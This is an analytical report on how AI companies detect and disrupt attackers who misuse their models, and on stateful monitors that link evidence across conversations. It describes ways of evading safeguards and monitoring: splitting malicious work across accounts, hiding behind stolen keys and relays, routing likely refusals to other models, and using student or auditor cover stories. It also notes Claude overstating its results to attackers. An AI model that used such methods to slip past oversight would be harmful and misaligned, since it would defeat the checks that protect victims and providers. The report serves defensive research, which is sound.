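Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic gives a refusal rate for an Iranian developer, GTG-30006, who used Claude to build malware and fake login pages. It has never published one for GTG-1002. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests. Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development, but it gives no figure for those requests. A run of refusals on one account would be a good reason to investigate its owner, but this developer had free accounts in 16 organisations and could have spread the refusals among them.

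### An attack under a customer's name

Anthropic's systems attribute each request to the customer whose API key came with it, so an attacker who steals a key can make requests in that customer's name. Anthropic says that in all these cases the attackers took the keys from its customers and didn't break into its own systems. It says a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, and use it as cover.

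Using a stolen key weakens several kinds of detection. A new account with a disposable email address and a suspicious payment card may attract attention, but the owner of a stolen key may have been a reliable customer for years. The attacker's requests are also mixed with the owner's. Suppose a company normally sends 50,000 requests a day and an attacker adds 2,000. The total rises by 4 percent, which might also happen on a busy day without an attacker. On a new account, those 2,000 requests would be the only traffic.

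The content of the requests is harder to hide. If an online shop uses its key to answer questions about deliveries, a request to collect passwords from a foreign server stands out, and a classifier that reads the request can flag it without knowing who owns the key. Misuse is harder to spot when the key's owner normally sends many kinds of requests. GTG-50020 took its keys from a system that an AI company used for automated evaluations, and such a company may send Claude almost anything.

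Once GTG-50020 had those keys, it automatically ran its attacks with them instead of its own keys. Anyone watching its previous account would have seen activity drop, as if the attacker had lost interest. It then used the same infrastructure to target about thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

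A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. During that time the attackers compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued to attack a non-profit they had already broken into. Anthropic doesn't say why the use of the key ended. The company may have noticed the attack, the key's owner may have noticed an unexpected bill, or the attackers may have moved on.

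GTG-50029, an activist, ran the whole campaign on stolen keys for about a month. The activist used several keys, so each owner's account held only part of the evidence. The harm in that time was considerable. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14, or about one every two days if the month covers the entire campaign. The month isn't necessarily the detection delay, because Anthropic may have noticed the activity earlier and needed time to find all the keys.

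Stolen keys also complicate the response. Closing the account would cut off an innocent business, so it is more sensible to cancel the key and warn its owner. An attacker who has another key can then continue. But the theft gives investigators a lead that an ordinary fraudulent account would not, because the key's owner has either been careless with it or has an intruder in its systems.

### Strangers behind one account

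Resellers buy access to Claude and pass it on to other people, often in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic may then know which account sent a request but not who wrote it.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable. The platform hid its location and reached Claude through a service with zero data retention.

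Under zero data retention, a provider can still screen requests while it processes them, but investigators can't later review a conversation that the classifiers missed. If GTG-1002 had used zero data retention throughout, Anthropic would have had far less evidence for its ten-day investigation.

Anthropic seems to have learned about the platform partly because the platform's developers were less careful than its customers. The developers built it with Claude through other accounts, outside the zero-retention channel, and in those accounts they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to blocked requests. Anthropic also writes that the blocked request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests that this one took a different route and that luck played some part in the discovery.

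The developers had also built a fallback that sent a request to another company's model when they expected Claude to refuse it. They later tightened this and wrote a test that failed if any such prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because they presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals. A refusal policy that works well can thus leave the provider with a misleadingly clean record of the customer. Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests, five of which would trigger Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic receives only the 95 harmless ones, while the other company receives the five alarming ones without the conversation around them.

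Relays can also make volume useless as a signal. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that offers its own Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the traffic was spread evenly, each account sent five or six requests a day. One of the customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and thought the answers came from Kimi. Anthropic discovered this user from the content of the requests, since nothing in the account data could have revealed the user.

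Anthropic said the "sustained nature" of GTG-1002's attack exposed it. If an attacker could spread the same work across accounts as thinly as Moonshot did, any one account would show little sustained activity, and the provider would have to connect the accounts before it could notice the attack.

### After the ban

Anthropic banned the biology platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks, the developers were working through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of harvesting Claude's answers on a huge scale to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba likewise moved its traffic quickly to a second pool.

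These are only the returns that Anthropic recognised. An operator who came back with different habits might look like a new customer, and Anthropic's reports would then not show the return. Anthropic has not said whether GTG-1002 or any of the five intruders came back.

Some actors don't need to regain access to Claude after a ban. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The service ran the platform on its own premises with local AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped the design work but not the surveillance. The exploits that GTG-10007 wrote and tested with Claude would presumably still work after a ban too.

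A ban at least delays the operator and forces them to get new identities, and Anthropic has begun to add other penalties. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, from October 2026, reports that the company now also caps the usage of persistent abusers and bills them for blocked queries. These measures target distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. They might be less effective against an intruder using a stolen key, because the victim would get the bill.

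### Tips from outside

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* web page lists four sources of leads: its detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. The chapter on influence operations gives some idea of the mix, with Anthropic attributing two of the nine cases to outside tips, two to internal detections and five to its own investigations. The last category is vague because an investigation can itself start from an alert or something in the news.

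One tip came from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which researches the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who was producing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Most of it read like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist. The outside researchers knew that Wagner had created and funded the station, and they independently confirmed who the people in the network were. Wagner's role was the decisive fact, but Anthropic could not establish it from the conversation alone, just as it could not establish that way whether a penetration test was authorized.

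The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned actor returning to its platform. Anthropic investigated and found a user in Kenya who was producing political posts in batches of fifty and telling Claude to make them look spontaneous. If an actor divides work between two companies, or moves from one to the other after a ban, the companies may be able to detect this only by sharing information. In 2025, public reporting had similarly led Anthropic to Claude accounts that North Koreans were using to hold remote jobs under false identities.

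Even a good public signal doesn't guarantee quick action. On 11 September 2025, a network of fake news websites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination that day. Its report only covers activity it disrupted from December onwards. If both dates are right, more than eleven weeks passed between the first sign and the ban. But Anthropic may have noticed the articles later and given their publication date as the detection date.

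No published intrusion case clearly began with a victim's tip, but one could help. If a company found an unfamiliar server's address in its logs and sent it to Anthropic, Anthropic could search stored conversations for the address and might find the account that had used the server to attack other victims.

### Indicators that outsiders can use

Security researchers complained in 2025 that Anthropic had published nothing they could use to search for GTG-1002. The September 2026 report greatly improves on this by including indicators of compromise for four of the five intruders, all except GTG-10007. These indicators include the attackers' internet addresses, domains they controlled and places where they sent stolen data. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that security teams can use them and that experts have largely applauded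 the report.

The indicators come late for blocking attacks, because some of the activity dates from months earlier and GTG-20006 used disposable servers and constantly rebuilt its malware. They are more useful for searching old records, where a match could also provide the independent confirmation that the GTG-1002 case lacks.

According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek business press, the news site The Insider used Anthropic's data to identify by name three alleged perpetrators in the Russian cases. This helps show who was responsible, but it doesn't establish what was stolen or how much Claude contributed.

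### Caught, and then chosen

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. The case reports include only actors that Anthropic caught and thought worth describing. The study of 832 banned accounts was also limited to actors Anthropic had caught, but not to those it thought worth describing.

For this reason the cases can't show how good Anthropic is at catching intruders. If it caught *c* of them and missed *m*, its recall is

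*c* / (*c* + *m*).

If Anthropic caught twenty cases, its recall would be 80 percent if it missed five and 10 percent if it missed 180, yet the published report could be identical. Martin points out that Anthropic doesn't provide broader figures on how much misuse it detects, so outsiders don't know the total number of cases caught (*c*) or missed (*m*).

The selection also distorts the delays in two directions. The known delays are too short because a campaign that began in July 2026 and takes nine months to discover can't be in a report published that September. But the published cases look worse than the average one because a campaign with 14 victims makes a more notable case study than one that Anthropic stopped at the first scan.

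Outside tips offer a partial solution. Suppose other organisations reported 20 intruders who used Claude, and Anthropic found that its own systems had already flagged 12 of them. That would suggest that its systems flag about 60 percent of the intruders that outsiders notice, though the estimate would not cover intruders that nobody notices. Anthropic could publish the figure without naming a victim or describing any of its checks.

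Anthropic appears to have published no further threat report by early December 2026. Its October publication on distillation includes performance figures, which ANI reports as an estimated fall of 90 to 99 percent in the data that unauthorised companies harvest and a false positive rate below 0.1 percent for the classifier that blocks them. Anthropic has released no such figures for the systems that look for intruders.

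## What do reports from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft add?

Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 in its own records, which showed only how the group used Claude. Other companies have also caught attackers who used AI, often starting from different evidence. OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic. Google offers the Gemini models but also runs an email service, a cloud business and the Android operating system, and it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Microsoft and Amazon each uncovered an attack that relied on AI services, and neither started from an AI provider's records.

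### Clues from outside the chat

In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wanted help with scripts and phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Phishing and scripting support* (2025), the activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. In at least one case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address registered to a ChatGPT account.

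Many people ask chatbots to write emails and scripts for legitimate reasons, so the requests alone may have been weak evidence. The email address connected an account to a real attack. It is unclear whether OpenAI found the account through this match or used the match to confirm an existing suspicion.

The group that Volexity described is probably the one the firm had suspected of using language models because of the group's odd decisions and fast pace. If so, Volexity had traces of the attacks, OpenAI had the accounts, and each company's evidence supported the other's. Nobody has published a similar match between attack traces and accounts for GTG-1002.

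OpenAI also drew on outside evidence about two other groups. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) describes users who developed password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked them to criminal groups after seeing them post evidence of their work in those groups' Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Korean-language malware support* (2025) describes accounts whose technical indicators overlapped with those in a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions.

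The Russian speakers first asked for malware directly. After OpenAI's safeguards blocked those requests, they asked for help with the code step by step, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. If someone asks for a password stealer, is refused and then asks for its components one at a time, the first request can reveal the purpose of the later ones. GTG-1002 may have avoided such a revealing request by using a cover story, though Anthropic hasn't published the group's early prompts.

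OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who developed Windows malware and hid it in a tool for video gamers. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, the actor opened accounts with temporary email addresses, used each for a single ChatGPT session, and made one small improvement to the malware each time. Each account had little history, but the same program presumably reappeared across sessions, and OpenAI could have used it to connect the accounts.

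These are still OpenAI's most useful published cases for a comparison with GTG-1002, because its 2026 reports have concentrated on other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and political influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's October report was also about influence operations.

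That October report does give a reason for caution about attackers' own records. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the operators of a Russian campaign used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes, and OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims. The operators had also asked the model to find events they could take credit for without having been involved. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, Claude itself overstated its results to the operators.

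### Students and security auditors

iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that the Iranian group MUDDYCOAST posed as university students to get help from Google's Gemini with custom malware. The group claimed to be working on final projects or writing papers on cyber security, a cover story that did not require a client.

The student cover story is harder for a model to check than GTG-1002's claim to be doing security testing. A security firm needs the owner's permission to test a network, so the model can at least ask the user about it, but a student writing a program for a course may not have a target at all.

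MUDDYCOAST then exposed its own infrastructure by asking Gemini for help with a script that would decrypt commands from a remote server and run them. The script contained the group's encryption keys and the domain names of its control servers, which send instructions to infected computers. Google used these details to disrupt the campaign more widely. They could help any provider that found them, but Anthropic, for example, would have had to pass the domains to other companies before anyone could block them in email or on people's devices.

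The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a pretext much closer to GTG-1002's. A group it calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on binary code, then asked for help finding flaws in routers and file-transfer software. The report also describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. The repetition may have made the account stand out, but Google does not say what led it to detect either group or how long detection took.

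### The value of a match

A match with a known attack can be much stronger evidence than a suspicious request. Suppose that a fraction *p* of accounts belong to intruders, and that a certain clue appears in a fraction *i* of the intruders' accounts and a fraction *h* of the honest ones. The chance that an account with the clue belongs to an intruder is

*ip* / (*ip* + *h*(1 − *p*)).

The numbers below are invented and assume that one account in 10,000 belongs to an intruder.

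| Clue | Intruders' accounts with it | Honest accounts with it | Chance that a flagged account is an intruder's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for code that runs remote commands | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The address of a secret control server | 5% | 1 in a million | 83% |
| The same address after a security firm publishes it | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

In this example, the secret address is an excellent reason to investigate an account, but it catches only one intruder in twenty. It also becomes much less useful once it is public, because defenders then paste it into chatbots to ask what it is. A company that investigates break-ins itself can learn such addresses before they appear in a public report, which gives it an advantage over a company that only runs a model.

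Google is well placed to make these comparisons. It based its May report on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and its own research, but it doesn't say in the report how it combines records from its different products or whether it does so routinely.

A malicious Android program called PROMPTSPY illustrates both the advantage and its limits. The program sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen, and Gemini replies with an action and its coordinates, such as a tap on a particular button. The program's instructions give Gemini a harmless role and present the task as a geometry problem. These requests might look to Google's systems like those of an ordinary phone automation app.

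Google disabled the assets associated with the attackers, checked its app store and found no apps containing the PROMPTSPY malware, and protected Android users against known versions with its built-in scanner. A company with only the model could have closed the account, but the attackers had designed PROMPTSPY so that they could replace its Gemini keys remotely. The antivirus company ESET identified the malware before Google did, even though Google had access to both the model and the phones.

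### A message drop on OpenAI's servers

In Microsoft's best-known case, the attackers relied even less on the model. In July 2025, a Microsoft team that helps organisations after break-ins found a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder send commands to a computer. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) explains that the program fetched its commands through an OpenAI interface for building AI assistants, which the attackers used to store and relay messages.

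*Microsoft Uncovers ‘SesameOp’ Backdoor Using OpenAI Assistants API for Stealthy C2*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the backdoor collected compressed and encrypted commands from OpenAI's servers, decrypted and ran them on the victim's machine, and posted the results back through the same interface. OpenAI would therefore have stored text that a classifier could not read. The attackers didn't need to deceive the model about their purpose because they were using the service to relay commands and results.

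The victim's security team might have seen a computer contacting OpenAI, which is now routine in many offices. Microsoft's responders could examine the machine and find the program that made the connection. Particle.news reports that OpenAI disabled the account after Microsoft told it about the case.

Microsoft found the intruders after they had been in the network for several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*. Anthropic gives a much shorter period for GTG-1002, two weeks at most, but Microsoft's figure measures the intruders' presence in one network, not the time since a first confirmed attack. The intruders may also have installed the backdoor some time after they entered the network. Microsoft made the case public on 3 November 2025, three to four months after discovering it.

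### Attack plans on an open server

Anthropic could not see GTG-1002's framework because the group kept it on its own machines. Amazon saw more of a less careful attacker's operation. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices, a widely used type of firewall, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in by trying weak passwords on login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

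Amazon found a publicly accessible server that held the attacker's malicious tools, attack plans written by AI, the source code of custom tools and the configurations of victims' devices. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that Amazon credits this poor security with giving it "comprehensive visibility" into the attacker's methods. Amazon could read the plans directly instead of inferring them from separate conversations.

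TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* reports that, beyond the firewalls, the attacker also got into several victims' Active Directory systems, which manage users and passwords, and stole password databases. The attacker also tried to get at the victims' backups, which suggested to Amazon that the attacker might have been preparing to demand a ransom.

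The attacker used several commercial AI services that AWS's summary doesn't name. According to Amazon, the discovery began with the server, not with an alert from any of these services. Amazon's own cloud wasn't involved in the attack, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. The files on a server are only what an attacker chose to save, so they may not show which requests a model refused or how many attempts it took to get a working tool.

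Google learned about a more automated attack in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server containing a framework called exploit_agent. The framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google considers this the first time it has seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement. GTG-1002's operators, by comparison, still approved the move to active exploitation.

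The server also held stolen data and scripts for more traditional attacks. Somebody had labelled the AI keys in a configuration file as being for a "pilot", and it isn't clear how much of the data exploit_agent had helped to steal. Finding an exploit on a server also doesn't prove that it works. After the makers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online. In this case, Google also had data from victims, which suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

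The framework was connected to several companies' models and to local ones, which run on computers under the attacker's control. Each provider would have received only the requests to its own models, and no provider would have received the requests to the local models. Google could see from the server how the parts fitted together.

Some attackers run a local model on a victim's computers. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, did this in compromised cloud systems during a campaign against US medical facilities. No AI provider could have detected the requests to that model. The cloud company or the account owner might have noticed the extra computing, even if they didn't know its purpose.

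Attackers who leave their servers open are probably careless in other ways, so these cases may not represent the more disciplined groups. Nobody has reported finding GTG-1002's framework on an open server. Google says attack frameworks currently give up stealth for speed and leave traces in network traffic and code, but it expects them to become stealthier.

### Six hours to steal, a day to revoke

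Google's September 2026 report describes an attack that would be hard to stop even with a daily review. ITPro reports that a criminal took over an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other people's passwords and similar credentials. All of this took less than six hours. The traffic came from the organisation's own cloud addresses, so it looked more legitimate than traffic from a rented server would have.

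Help Net Security describes another case in which attackers used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to a language model in about 24 hours, until someone revoked the credentials. Even two million calls in a day would average about 23 per second, well above the "multiple per second" that Anthropic reported for GTG-1002's peak. Yet this traffic continued for about a day, long enough for an attacker as fast as the one in the six-hour case to finish four campaigns.

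It is unclear whether the provider, the owner or somebody else revoked the credentials. An owner may notice this kind of theft from the bill, because fraudulent charges in some of Mandiant's cases passed $100,000 in a day. A smaller attack might cost too little for the owner to notice.

### One attack, several providers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform and that attackers may use different models at different stages. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) had already described this as increasingly common.

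Google found a Chinese-linked group, UNC5673, using relay software that combines accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. If such a relay spreads 900 requests evenly over 30 accounts, 10 at each of three companies, each company receives 300 requests and each account receives 30. Google suggests that providers look at the relays' network infrastructure, since requests from many accounts may pass through the same servers.

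This would help a provider find accounts that belong together, but those accounts would not necessarily be dangerous, because the relay software is publicly available and people also use it to share the cost of a subscription. The provider would still need evidence of what the users were doing, perhaps from another company.

A provider can find such evidence in an attack that did not involve its own model. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned to attack many organisations through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login step of a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe they had used Gemini. The script had unusually tidy code, many explanatory notes and a severity score that the AI had apparently made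 up. Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

If Google is right about the AI, another company may have stored the conversation in which the model wrote the script. If Google shared the script, that company could search its records for distinctive lines and perhaps find the criminals' account. In its May report, Google mentions working with the tool's maker but doesn't say whether it contacted other AI developers.

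Companies do exchange some information. OpenAI says it shares findings with other companies and the authorities, and one of its tips led Anthropic to the political account in Kenya. On 13 November 2026 the FBI also warned organisations about ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework that attackers had used since at least August. However, the companies don't publish how many tips they receive or how quickly they act on them.

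### What the companies disclose

The number of accounts a company bans is a poor substitute for such figures. A developer who opens a temporary account for each of 50 short sessions could add 50 to the total, while an intruder who uses one stolen key might add nothing. OpenAI gave no number for the operations in its October 2026 report, and even a precise count would not give a detection rate.

The companies' accounts differ more in what they reveal about individual cases.

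| Company | How it explains the discovery | Timing | Harm | Limits on what it could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An automated alert for GTG-1002; often nothing for later intruders | At most two weeks for GTG-1002, from the first confirmed attack | A handful of intrusions for GTG-1002; more detail in some later cases | It sees only the use of Claude |
| OpenAI | Links to outside reports, email addresses or Telegram posts, but not clearly the first alert | No clear delay for the cyber cases above | Mostly malware development, and links to phishing that other firms reported | It calls itself only one part of a larger system |
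| Google | Sometimes an exposed server or an outside firm; often unclear for Gemini accounts | No detection delays in the May 2026 report; some attack speeds in later ones | Varies; the planned zero-day attack may never have happened | It says when it believes attackers did not use Gemini |
| Microsoft, for SesameOp | Its responders were investigating a break-in | Intruders present for several months | Long-term access to one network | It saw the victim's side and needed OpenAI for the account |
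| Amazon, for the FortiGate case | An attacker's open server | Campaign dates of 11 January to 18 February 2026 | Over 600 devices, and some deeper break-ins | It had the attacker's saved files, not the AI providers' records |

OpenAI's description of itself comes from the June 2025 edition of its series, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google's reports are the hardest to interpret as evidence about a provider's monitoring, because they mix cases discovered in different ways. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) explains that the September 2026 edition draws on Mandiant's investigations, misuse of Gemini and activity in criminal communities. Some of its cases were discovered on victims' computers, so they are not evidence that Google's monitoring of Gemini worked.

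Microsoft and Amazon explain most clearly how they found their cases, perhaps because revealing their methods harms them less. Attackers who learn that Amazon read an open server can secure the next one, but they probably already knew that leaving it open was a mistake. Anthropic has a better reason to keep the details of its checks private, but that reason applies much less to the date of the first alert.

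## Can monitoring across many conversations catch a divided attack sooner?

GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts and sessions, but every request to Claude still went through Anthropic. Anthropic therefore had access to all of those requests without another company's help, which a provider may need when an attacker uses several companies' models. A monitor that judges each conversation alone can't use this access to combine evidence across conversations. Researchers call such a monitor stateless because it keeps nothing from one item to the next. A stateful monitor keeps evidence and combines it, so thirty slightly suspicious requests can raise an alert even if none would alone.

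Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, with GTG-1002 as their main real-world example (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). They write that Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. That fairly describes the ten-day investigation, but may not describe the automated alert that prompted it.

### From a single request to an alert

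Suppose someone asks Claude Code to check whether a password works on five servers. In Brown and colleagues' design, a language model first reads the request and the conversation so far, then gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. This request might score 0.4, which is too low for a refusal.

The monitor then looks for related conversations. It converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares the embedding with its clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from any account. If no cluster is close enough, the request starts a new one. Otherwise it joins the nearest cluster and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. Clusters make the search fast enough for live traffic. If a million earlier conversations form 5,000 clusters, the monitor makes 5,000 comparisons instead of a million.

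Next, the monitor keeps a list of the most suspicious conversations in each cluster, leaving out exact duplicates. It adds up the highest scores and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It also requires a minimum number of conversations that are each fairly suspicious, so one very high score isn't enough.

If the cluster meets both conditions, a language model reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious conversations and decides whether to allow it. The monitor also does this when a request scores high by itself, but not quite high enough to be refused outright. The model's instructions give more weight to similar attack steps in several sessions than to repetition within one. This reading is slow but rarely needed. In the researchers' simulation, about 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

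A provider could also send such cases to human investigators instead of letting a model decide, which would be slower but might avoid some wrongful refusals.

### Thirty weak clues

Adding up scores is a practical shortcut, but calculating with probabilities shows more clearly how useful weak evidence can be and what can go wrong.

In this invented example, the odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 100,000 before the provider has looked at any requests. The user then makes a series of requests, each of which is 1.5 times likelier under attack than under benign use. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. After *n* linked requests, the odds are

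1.5<sup>*n*</sup> / 100,000,

and the probability of an attack is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Linked requests | The odds grow by a factor of | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3.2% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 66% |
| 40 | 11 million | 99% |

After ten requests, the provider would still have almost no reason to look at this user. An attack becomes more likely than not at the twenty-ninth request. A monitor that sees only one request at a time never has more evidence than the first row shows, however accurately it assesses each request.

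Some clues are much stronger. For example, a tool might return a password in one account, and another account might use it an hour later. If that were 1,000 times more likely in an attack than in ordinary use, it would be as strong a clue as 17 of the weak requests combined. A provider would do better to search for the password itself than to compare embeddings, since the two conversations may otherwise have little in common.

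The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, and an agent's requests usually aren't. An agent that checks thirty servers sends thirty nearly identical requests, and after the first, the rest are predictable whether or not the user is an attacker. Suppose the thirty requests come in ten groups of three, and the second and third in each group follow automatically from the first. The provider then has only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the probability of an attack is 0.06 percent. A monitor that counted all thirty would report 66 percent, more than a thousand times too high, and it would make this error whether the user was a spy or an honest security tester.

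Requests from different people can be correlated too. When a serious flaw in popular software becomes public, thousands of administrators may ask about it on the same day. Their conversations could form a cluster even though nobody is coordinating them.

The result also depends on linking the right requests. If an attacker spreads the thirty requests evenly over three accounts and the provider can't connect them, it calculates a 0.06 percent probability that each account belongs to an attacker. With ten accounts, the probability for each falls to about 0.003 percent. Wrongly combining one request each from thirty honest users is just as serious a mistake, because the provider then calculates a 66 percent probability of an attacker who doesn't exist.

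### What should count as the same attacker?

The simplest way to link requests is by account. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the parts that a given kind of attack requires, such as a form that collects passwords and an email template for phishing. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and ticks off the parts they supplied. The monitor flags the user once enough parts are ticked off. Each part counts only once, even if the user receives it again, which reduces the problem of correlated requests.

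On 336 test scenarios, a monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6 percent of the attacks, and the checklist caught 75.0 percent. A similarly small share of each one's flags were wrong. A simpler method, which shows a language model a user's 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions, caught 72.0 percent, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. The checklist lost less recall when the researchers filled a user's history with 25 copies of one session. Its recall fell from 73 to 66 percent, while the simpler method's fell from 59 to 43 percent because the copies crowded out other evidence.

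The test covered only two kinds of attack, phishing and making a firebomb, and experts have to write a checklist before the monitor can recognise an attack. GTG-1002's cover story would also be a problem for a checklist, which by design records only what users obtained, not what they say they want. A penetration tester may obtain exactly the same things as an intruder.

A larger limitation is that Isak and Dressman assume the attacker keeps one account. GTG-1002 had many, and other attackers have worked under the names of customers whose keys they stole. The researchers suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address, but have not tested this.

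Brown and colleagues' monitor links conversations by their content, so it can match similar requests from different accounts without information about who owns them. This might have worked quite well on GTG-1002, whose software may have sent almost the same instructions for each of its roughly 30 targets. But two people can send similar requests without working together.

Better clustering can't fully solve the problem, because attackers may be able to keep trying under identities that a monitor can't link. In that case, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, the monitor can't dependably stop divided attacks without refusing too many honest requests, unless it has further evidence of which requests belong together.

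### A test on 27,200 harmless conversations

To test their monitor, Brown and colleagues first built a working divided attack. They gave one model, the supervisor, a full task from a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, and it passed small pieces to instances of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. The supervisor solved none of the hard tasks alone, but solved 37 percent with this help.

A standard monitor, which read each conversation separately, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. It also caught this attack later. The monitor typically flagged a task divided within a single conversation while the agent was still gaining access, but when the pieces were in separate conversations, the agents could complete essentially the whole break-in first.

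The researchers then hid the attacks in simulated traffic. The harmless conversations came from published records of coding agents and web chats, and outnumbered the harmful ones by either 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. At the higher ratio, there were 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. The researchers tested 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. The stateful and standard monitors used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so neither had the advantage of a better model.

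A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
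| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows are the easiest to interpret because both monitors catch the same share of campaigns. With memory, the stateful monitor would wrongly interrupt about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations, roughly half the standard monitor's total of about 2,450.

This is a substantial improvement, but even if the stateful monitor had flagged all 272 harmful conversations, more than four in five of its flags would have been false alarms.

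The researchers found that their monitor performed much better with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one than with 100. One likely reason is that a larger pool contains more harmless conversations that resemble parts of an attack. These can end up in the attacker's cluster and take up space in the short list that the reviewing model reads. A real provider's traffic would presumably contain far more such conversations.

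The definition of a caught campaign is also generous. If an attacker has twenty accounts and the monitor refuses one request, the campaign counts as caught even though the attacker could continue with the other nineteen. The value of that refusal would depend largely on whether it also led someone to investigate the rest of the cluster.

### How much sooner?

Brown and colleagues measure detection delay as the number of harmful steps the attacker completes before the monitor flags one, so a monitor that refuses the first harmful step has a delay of zero. If the monitor misses a campaign, they count the campaign's full length as the delay.

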